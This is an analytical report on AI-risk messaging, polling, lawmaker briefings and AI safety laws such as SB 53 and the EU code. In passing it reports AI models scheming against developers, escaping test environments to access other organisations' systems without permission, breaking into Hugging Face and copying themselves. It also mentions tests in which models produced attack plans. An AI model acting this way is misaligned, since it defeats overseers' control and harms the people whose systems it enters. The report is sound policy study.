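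The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same survey, so the drop from 63% to 21% can't be due to events or different samples. Many people who preferred a ban to no rules preferred standards to both. This fits the Quinnipiac result, in which 47% chose slowing down when it was offered. A campaigner could truthfully say that most Americans support a pause, and an opponent that only a fifth want a ban.

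Support for banning data centres also depended on the alternative offered. In the June survey, 57% of voters preferred a local ban to allowing data centres with no special AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%.

Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a way to reject both alternatives. In late September, 42% of registered voters told the Quinnipiac University Poll that Democrats would handle AI better, 29% chose Republicans, and 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC survey at about the same time, 23% chose Democrats, 21% chose Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither party. AP-NORC interviewed all adults, not just registered voters, but the wording probably explains most of the gap.

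Polls tend to show higher support when people only have to agree with a statement. In the June survey, between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI, including one in favour of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% when voters considered specific proposals or chose between two approaches. Few people would object to an off switch when nobody has said what it would cost or who would control it. The statement about losing control also combined a belief about the danger with a demand that Congress act, so voters who accepted only one had no accurate way to answer.

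*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when registered voters had to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development of AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most chose caution even though the question mentioned a rival, whereas Holden Karnofsky fears that warnings about powerful AI will make listeners want to race. His main concern is national security officials, who may answer differently.

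In December 2025, two political scientists tested trade-offs more systematically for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

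People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It looks small beside the 86% who support safety standards, partly because many pairs had the same priority in both proposals. If the researchers paired the eight possible proposals at random without repeats, about 60% of people would have chosen safety when one proposal put safety first and the other put innovation first, which is still a much smaller majority than 86%.

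The researchers asked separately about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, describing both benefits and risks each time. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. This result is mildly discouraging for tailoring, because it suggests people want similar priorities whether thinking about their jobs or weapons. However, the researchers didn't match the subject to what each person feared, and none of the three subjects was loss of control.

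People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as risky, thought its effects on society were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. A loss-of-control message might therefore increase the preference for safety by making AI seem less predictable, while a message about a familiar harm might do so by making people feel more personally affected. The researchers didn't try to change these beliefs, so both possibilities still need testing.

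In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 78% of voters chose standards that would prevent both the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI evading human control over having no regulation. Some may have wanted protection from only one of these. To separate the two, pollsters could mention bioweapons to a random half of the sample and loss of control to the other half. They could also make the alternative a temporary ban, so that support for the standards starts lower and has more room to rise. With about 1,000 people, they could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 points or more, so they would need a larger sample to find the smaller effects that messages usually have.

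## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

Some campaigners brief legislators directly, because legislators write the rules on AI. ControlAI has told British parliamentarians openly that AI could cause human extinction, and between a third and a half of those it briefed then publicly backed its campaign. Members of the US Congress have watched researchers use AI to plan terrorist attacks, and several were alarmed afterwards. Nobody seems to have tried both approaches on similar groups of lawmakers, so these reports don't show which works better.

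### A 45-minute briefing on extinction

Leticia García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser who posts as leticiagarcia, had about 45 minutes with each parliamentarian and usually brought a colleague. Just over a third of the people she briefed were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She estimated that 80 to 85% of those she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it occasionally for simple tasks.

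She starts with the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians scan the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. If they suspect that the chief executives on the list are hyping their own products, she points to the scientists who also signed, one of whom left Google to speak about the risks. She then says she once asked herself why the people building AI would fear it.

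She answers that AI, unlike ordinary software, is "grown, not built", and that companies are now building agents as well as tools. She waits until after this to bring up systems that scheme, meaning they secretly work against their developers' wishes. Her main example is a 2024 experiment by the research group Apollo Research, which she can show in a video less than two minutes long. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before anyone uses them.

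The meeting ends with a request to support ControlAI's campaign. In a follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) recalls a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions the next steps earlier. Her experience matches the research on fear, in which frightening messages worked better when they included something people could do.

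A briefing like this combines famous names, an explanation, an example, a remedy and a personal request. Any of these could have led to the signature. A briefing on bioweapons that opened with Nobel laureates and closed with a clear request might work as well or better.

### One danger for every party

García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their party. In her comments as leticiagarcia, she mentioned technical training and experience of writing regulation, such as the European Union's data protection law. She still held this view after twice as many meetings, and added that it could help if a lawmaker had worked on environmental problems or had a child working in the technology industry.

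This is a reason to doubt that campaigners can tell from a politician's party which danger to emphasize. But it is one person's impression, and she gave every party the same warning, so she could not have seen whether Conservatives would have responded better to a message about terrorists.

She does adapt her explanations and examples to the person in front of her, but she refuses to change the danger she describes, the proposed solution or the request. Her reason, which is close to Nate Soares's argument for candour, is that lawmakers will notice if a campaigner's message varies with the audience and will stop trusting the campaigner. That would be a bigger problem in a parliament, where members talk to each other, than in an online advertisement.

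### What the signatures mean

Before the campaign started, ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and staff members, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. Evidently the word doesn't put every politician off, and campaigners have reason to be wary of insiders who are sure that it will.

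Parliamentarians who sign the statement commit to less than it first seems. Its opening sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A parliamentarian could accept that they stated this without sharing their fear. The statement then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, and warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised.

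The text never mentions AI escaping human control. A lawmaker who worried only about terrorists or hostile states getting superintelligent AI could have signed it. The signatures therefore show that an extinction briefing can win public support for regulation, but they are weaker evidence that the signatories came to believe AI could escape human control.

A politician also risks little by signing, apart from some ridicule. About 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Some of the others may never have been asked to co-sponsor it, but the difference suggests how much support a campaign can lose when it asks for more.

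A later appeal did better. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### From one in three to one in two

ControlAI has briefed lawmakers in several countries, with results that are hard to compare.

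| Place and date | People briefed | Public supporters | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | – | One in three |
| UK, May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | About 48.5% |
| Canada, November 2026 | More than 135 lawmakers | More than 40 | – |
| US, May 2026 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | – | – |

The 48.5% figure comes from lgonza's assessment. It covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and it leaves out everyone who signed without a meeting. Dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings would give 78%, which is much too high because some signatories never had a meeting.

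These exclusions remove the easiest successes, so they cannot explain why the rate is higher than the earlier one in three. The rate may be higher because the first parliamentarians had another year to decide, because the advisers had more practice, or because later listeners had read more about AI in the news and could see that dozens of colleagues had already signed.

The assessment is also not fully independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they used data from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclose all of this. ControlAI's own impact report (2026) gives the same rate, "~1 in 2".

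The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatories is a lot. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three people working on it. A campaign for a referendum on EU membership gained about 87 in its one year, and a climate campaign called Zero Hour gained about 45 a year. These figures weaken the argument that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction. But none of the other campaigns was about AI misuse, so the comparison doesn't show what a campaign about terrorists using AI would have achieved with the same staff.

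Both British rates also leave out the people who never agreed to a meeting. Suppose 10% of parliamentarians accept an invitation to hear about extinction and half of those sign, which is 5% of everyone invited. If 20% accept an invitation to hear about terrorism and a third of those sign, nearly 7% of those invited sign, even though the success rate per meeting is lower.

Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that one ControlAI employee in Canada has given more than 200 briefings since July 2025. He briefed 135 lawmakers. If all of the 40 or so supporters were among them, about 30% of the lawmakers he briefed signed, which is close to the first British figure.

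ControlAI reports giving over 100 briefings to members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025, but it doesn't say how many of them went on to support its proposal for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban in September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

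Briefings may have had little to do with lawmakers' growing concern about loss of control. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links that concern to the year's cyber incidents. It is also unclear how much briefings mattered in Britain, and lgonza concedes that some parliamentarians might have reached similar views without ControlAI.

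### A dinner and a book

Soares's evidence that officials are ready for blunt warnings is more anecdotal. In the essay MIRI published, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their worries were much bigger. The official feared that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and thought this could begin within three years.

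The guests chose a familiar danger, Iran, because they wrongly assumed a politician would be more comfortable with it, when the official already feared superintelligence. Soares tells the story as a case for courage, but it also fits the case for tailoring, since a speaker who first asked what the official feared would have talked about superintelligence. Soares doesn't name the official or say how many dinners went differently, and he notes that some people think politicians in such settings just repeat what their supporters want to hear.

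His other evidence comes from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He thinks he and his co-author approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Holden Karnofsky expects such people to hear a warning about powerful AI as a reason to race, but at least five of them were willing to endorse a book that argues against building it at all.

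With only seven people, the true share of the profession who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, even if they were a random sample, and Soares presumably didn't pick them at random. By contrast, most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Soares tried to keep a table of every request, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall rate.

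A more telling reaction came from a friend who had helped draft California's SB 1047 and disagreed with Soares about how blunt to be. The friend said the endorsements were slightly changing their view of what people in Washington would accept, but was unsure that bluntness would have worked two years earlier. Soares was promoting the book when he wrote this, and people who praise a book may not support a law.

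### Showing lawmakers an attack plan

On 22 April 2026, counterterrorism researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let members of the House of Representatives try AI models that answer dangerous questions. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints Dana Nickel's news report on the event. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. In research the centre gave to reporters, a model with safeguards refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while one without them supplied instructions.

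This was a vivid misuse message, and for Garbarino the imagined victim was someone like himself. The members Nickel quotes were clearly shaken. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "really scary" and said AI was supposed to have guardrails.

He treated the missing filter as the problem, as critics of misuse messages would predict. His colleague Andy Ogles noticed how easily anyone could get most of the tools. That makes filters look less adequate, because a law requiring companies to filter requests would not remove models that people already have. None of the members quoted spoke of AI acting against its developers' wishes, and the researchers had given them no particular reason to.

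Nickel doesn't mention any request to sign or sponsor something, so the session has no success rate to compare with ControlAI's. Reporters also tend to quote the most striking reactions, and members who were bored or unconvinced may have left without comment. Biosecurity groups also brief officials, but they don't seem to have published figures on whom they met and what those officials did next.

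A warning about misuse has since led to plans for a Senate hearing. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, describes tests by the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced an attack plan within 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, responded by promising that one of her first hearings would cover AI risks. Hassan had requested the investigation herself, so she didn't need persuading, but the findings may still help her persuade colleagues.

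In November, the tests also showed that ordinary commercial models don't reliably refuse to plan attacks, contrary to what people might have concluded from the April demonstration.

### From "how to do it" to "do it for you"

Garbarino's later comments suggest how a lawmaker might come to worry about more than misuse. By June he had also seen Anthropic demonstrate its Mythos model, which broke into a bank's systems on instruction. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relays an interview in which he spoke of attacks on pipelines and water supplies, and noted that AI agents could act without a human prompting them. He estimated that 95% of his colleagues "don't understand what the hell's going on."

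He had gone from AI that explains a crime to AI that carries one out, which is about half of a stepped message. In his examples, a person still gives the order. The remaining step would be an agent that does something nobody ordered, as OpenAI's models did a month later. His case doesn't show that the misuse demonstration prepared him for this, because he had also seen the Mythos demonstration and chairs a committee that deals with cyberattacks anyway.

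Other members reach the larger fear without that preparation. At a House roundtable six days before the April demonstration, members raised chatbots in government offices, fake pornography, energy use and AI that might refuse military orders. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. A campaigner who looked only at Crane's party and military record would probably have talked to him about terrorists.

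### Loss of control as a security threat

Some speakers still describe the unfamiliar danger but use the language of national security, an approach that resembles moral reframing. ControlAI's statement and the March amendment both do this. The amendment describes superintelligent AI as systems that can "escape human oversight" and threaten international stability. García Martínez quotes a British minister, Peter Kyle, who told a security conference in Munich in 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

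Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, has tried tailoring AI risk messages to listeners' fears in Congress. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes the replies to his testimony at a House hearing. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

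Tokuda's question treats an uncontrolled system as a danger to whoever builds it, which is what Karnofsky hopes for. But security language can also lead listeners back to the idea of an AI race. At the April roundtable, Beall himself warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress neglected national security. Because a listener could take away either message, a speaker who wants caution would do well to say, as Tokuda did, that the danger includes American systems.

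The security framing also gives officials who already deal with terrorists a role in controlling AI itself. Under the shutdown bill that House members introduced in July, companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, whose researchers had run the April demonstration. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters.

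### How to compare the briefings fairly

A fair test would begin with one neutral invitation to a briefing on AI risks, so that the same kinds of people accept. The organisers would then randomly assign them to hear a misuse, loss-of-control or stepped message, and keep the briefings otherwise alike. The briefers would need to be sincerely worried about both dangers and end every briefing with the same request. Someone with no stake in the result should tally the responses.

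After counting signatures, the organisers could record over the following year who asked a parliamentary question, sponsored an amendment or voted for a bill, and whether it concerned filters, testing or limits on training. García Martínez looks for actions because, she says, parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. The organisers could also ask each person which dangers they believe in, since ControlAI's statement leaves that open.

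Finding enough lawmakers would be difficult. The organisers would need about 165 people for each message, or nearly 500 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 33% and 48%. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in all countries combined. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% would take about 385 people per message, or about 770 for two messages, which is more than the number of MPs in the House of Commons.

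Lawmakers also talk to each other, so those who heard about terrorists would soon hear about extinction from their colleagues. Local councillors could be a practical substitute. Britain has about 17,000, judging by the figures in lgonza's assessment, spread across hundreds of councils, so organisers could give each council a single message. Councillors don't write AI laws, but they are politicians who have to defend their signatures to voters.

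## Which dangers laws and government institutes ended up covering

Most recent rules on AI cover loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, which is not what we would expect if warnings about misuse had pushed alignment out of view. Laws in California and New York and a European Union code all list loss of control, and in September 2026 six American companies promised the White House that they would monitor their models' alignment. The duties are mostly to write plans, publish them and report incidents, and they are no stricter for misuse than for loss of control. None of these texts limits the training of powerful models.

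### One veto, two explanations

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. The harms it listed were mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and grave crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Some of the bill's duties addressed AI escaping control, although the list did not include that danger as such. Developers would have had to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested. They would also have had to be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

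State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, defended the bill by warning about misuse. He asked KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, whether AI should make it easier to "shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon", and added that this was "not science fiction at all". Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* likewise describes the bill as a measure against "bad actors". The state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

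Nate Soares had advised the drafters to write openly about extinction and to ask for much tougher rules. In the essay MIRI published, he recalls that one of them took the veto as proof that this advice was "dead wrong". The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed.

Soares thought politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect large technology companies from new competitors. Soares took these to be the objections of people who saw AI as an ordinary young industry.

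The veto fits both readings because it shows only what happened to the bill as written. Soares and the drafter disagree about how a milder bill or a blunter one would have fared, and nobody introduced either. The drafter's reading implies that a bill loses support as it becomes more alarming, while Soares's implies that politicians take a bill more seriously when it is open about the danger.

Newsom's stated reasons don't settle the question either, because they aren't about whether the bill was too alarming or not alarming enough. *Regulating the Future* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that he objected to the bill because it picked out models by cost and size instead of by what they did. He also warned of a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models would escape the rules.

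Other causes of the veto are easy to find. Newsom noted early in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including the scope of the shutdown duty and what would count as perjury. Cruz and Vance, whom Soares quotes, had no vote on the California bill.

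Soares also understates the bill's reach when he says it "more-or-less" required annual safety reports. It would have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Companies had reason to oppose that liability whichever danger the bill's supporters talked about.

Cruz's later conduct is better evidence for Soares than the veto is. In September 2026 LaCasse relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with senators from both parties. Sources told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. A blunt warning had apparently helped persuade a senator whom Soares once cited as unpersuaded. But the same warning might have achieved little in 2024,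 before AI models had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI had itself asked Congress for a safety law.

### The milder law that listed loss of control

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that it covers loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. A "catastrophic risk" is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model does one of three things:

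1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item is misuse and the third is loss of control. The second could be either, because a criminal may have told the model to commit the crime or the model may have started it unprompted. The law apparently does not cover a cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervises the AI system, however much damage the attack does. In this respect, it covers misuse less fully than the behaviour of systems acting alone.

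The rules on reporting incidents have the same emphasis. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred. The fourth, which counts even if nobody has been hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore need not report a terrorist who got useful advice about a pathogen from its model but was arrested before using it.

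Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only inside the company, such as a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These requirements partly address Eli Lifland's worry that outsiders lose sight of models companies consider too dangerous to release, although the summaries are confidential.

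SB 53 is still much weaker than SB 1047. It lets companies decide how much danger is acceptable and how to reduce it, with civil penalties if they break the law's rules, for example by not following their own plans. California has not revived the shutdown duty, which was the part of SB 1047 that dealt most directly with loss of control. SB 53 doesn't include one, and LaCasse notes that neither do two other laws Newsom signed in 2026, on independent assessors and auditors of AI. Members of Congress have tried to revive the duty in the bill they introduced after the attack on Hugging Face.

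Comparing the two California bills can't settle whether the drafter or Soares was right, because SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in two ways, and either could have led to its success. Its duties were milder, as the drafter would have advised, and it was more open about loss of control, which was part of what Soares wanted. But it never mentions extinction, and Soares would hardly call its duties tough.

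Newsom's approval of SB 53 also casts doubt on one reason he gave for the veto, that rules for large models create a false sense of security. SB 53 picks out models by the computing power used to train them, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By that reasoning, it should create a false sense of security too. Perhaps he minded less because this law cost companies less, or because a report on AI policy published under his name in the meantime had changed his mind.

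New York's RAISE Act adds little independent evidence. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its list of dangers, as summarized by the law firm Davis Polk, matches California's and includes a model that evades control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical plans and transparency reports. New York adds an office in its financial regulator to enforce the law. Its legislators may have included loss of control because they cared a great deal about it or because they wanted companies to face one set of rules.

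### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers loss of control in the most detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources.

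For each of the four risks, a signatory tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds safeguards if it isn't, and reports to the EU's AI Office. A company with excellent filters against bioweapons requests would not be following the code if it had never looked for deception.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the order as "light-touch" and focused on cyber risks. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. This fits the prediction that a familiar danger crowds out a less familiar one.

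The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, fits it less well. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close account of the text. The companies promise internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls.

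The clause on unintended hacking concerns what the systems themselves might do, and it probably resulted more from events than from anyone's message. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links it to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Although an earlier order was about hackers, the accord less than four months later still covered unintended behaviour.

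The companies may have committed to less on alignment than the accord seems to suggest. It mentions alignment alongside hacking and weapons, so a company could argue that it has monitored alignment once it has checked that its models refuse dangerous requests in those areas. Reports also differ on what the auditors will examine. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is close to a test of alignment. According to webindia123 and Mascellino, they will assess whether the companies' controls work as intended. Controls such as filters could pass that test even if the model itself had an aim that nobody intended.

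Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies agreed to form internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

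| Text | Dangers listed | Is loss of control listed? | Duties that apply to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, crimes by poorly supervised models | Indirectly | Ability to shut models down, safety plan, incident reports |
| SB 53 (2025) | Weapons, crimes by unsupervised models, evading control | Yes | Published plan, summaries on internal use, incident reports |
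| RAISE Act (amended 2026) | The same as SB 53 | Yes | The same plan and transparency reports, incident reports |
| EU code (2025, voluntary) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Yes | Tests, safeguards, reports to the AI Office |
| White House accord (2026, voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | In part | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |

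SB 1047 described loss of control in the least detail but had the strongest duty to prevent it. A campaigner who counts how many laws mention the danger could therefore see progress while the rules get weaker. Rules against misuse have weakened too. SB 53 doesn't require companies to install filters against weapons requests or to fix a misaligned model.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to study and test advanced models, and both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. To many people who worry about loss of control, the renaming looked like the displacement they had feared.

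The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its announcement stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it set up a new team on criminal misuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the Munich conference that same week that risks might come from the models themselves.

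The institute's later work supports what he said. The research agenda it published that May included both alignment and control, where control means preventing harm from a system that may be misaligned. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with money from several partners. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December included tests of whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. Success rates on these tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

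Alignment work at the institute therefore grew in the year it was renamed, although work on crime and hacking may have grown faster. Bias, a present harm rather than a form of loss of control, was the subject that clearly lost out.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the institute to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems. The announcement did not mention alignment or loss of control.

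A month later the White House published a broad plan for AI. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes biosecurity and national security assessments. It also includes research on interpretability, or working out why a model behaves as it does, which could help reveal an unintended aim. The government kept some of this work, but the plan put the Pentagon's research agency in charge of a programme on interpretability and control, with the renamed centre as a partner.

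It's harder to say that alignment work at the American institute shrank, because there may not have been much to begin with. Its best-known tests before the renaming, on OpenAI and Anthropic models in late 2024, covered biology, hacking, software development and how well safeguards held up. The institute was renamed under a new administration that disliked the previous one's approach to AI, which is a likelier cause of the change than whether campaigners warned about terrorists or runaway AI.

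### Filters and alignment inside companies

AI companies could become complacent if they treat better filters as evidence that their models are under control. Two cases from 2026 show that the quality of a company's filters is little evidence of how well it controls its models.

Anthropic monitors its customers for dangerous requests, and in September it disclosed the five cases of possible help with biological weapons. By the end of that month, Mascellino reports, it had also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Unlike the biological weapons cases, which began with customers, these four began in Anthropic's own tests, so catching every malicious customer would not have prevented any of them.

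OpenAI had a similar gap, since filters on customers' requests could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. This is evidence of neglect, but it would be evidence of this particular kind of complacency only if the executives had ignored the warnings because their filters were working well, and Basu doesn't report that.

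Neither company seems to have offered its misuse filters as proof that its models were aligned. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning implies that the problem is unsolved, but it is weak evidence of what the company's managers believe, because a company selling shares has a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong.

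The accord comes closer to offering that reassurance, because its signatories say the four layers of checks will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". If the auditors examine only filters and defences against hackers, that conclusion would go well beyond their evidence. The obvious remedy is to publish what each auditor tested, including whether anyone checked for models that behave differently when they detect no sign of monitoring.

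People have interpreted the accord differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks Sacks treated the matter as finished. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Sacks's reaction looks similar to the responses in the carbon tax experiments, where support for a tax fell when people heard about an easier remedy. But he had opposed strict regulation before, so the accord may have given him an argument without changing his mind.

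### What a vote for a list conceals

Even a complete record of these laws could not show which message produced them. SB 53 put three dangers in one definition, so a legislator who feared only terrorists could vote for it because of the first, and one who feared only runaway systems could do so because of the third. The law would look the same if concern about misuse had won nearly all the votes and loss of control had been included without winning many. That would support Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that concern about one harm can produce rules against another, but the text cannot confirm that it happened.

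Besides campaigners' messages, company lobbying, expert reports, elections and accidents all shaped the final texts. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers had already adopted voluntary safety plans, and the legislature wanted more consistent reporting from them. A rule that mostly requires companies to publish what they already write is easier to pass, whichever danger it mentions.

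Researchers would learn more from successive drafts of a bill than from finished laws. If legislators tended to delete clauses about loss of control while keeping those about weapons, that would be a sign of crowding out. Researchers could also compare committees that had heard mainly about misuse with committees that had heard about both misuse and loss of control. They could ask members before the vote which part of the bill mattered most to them, since otherwise they would be guessing why anyone voted yes.
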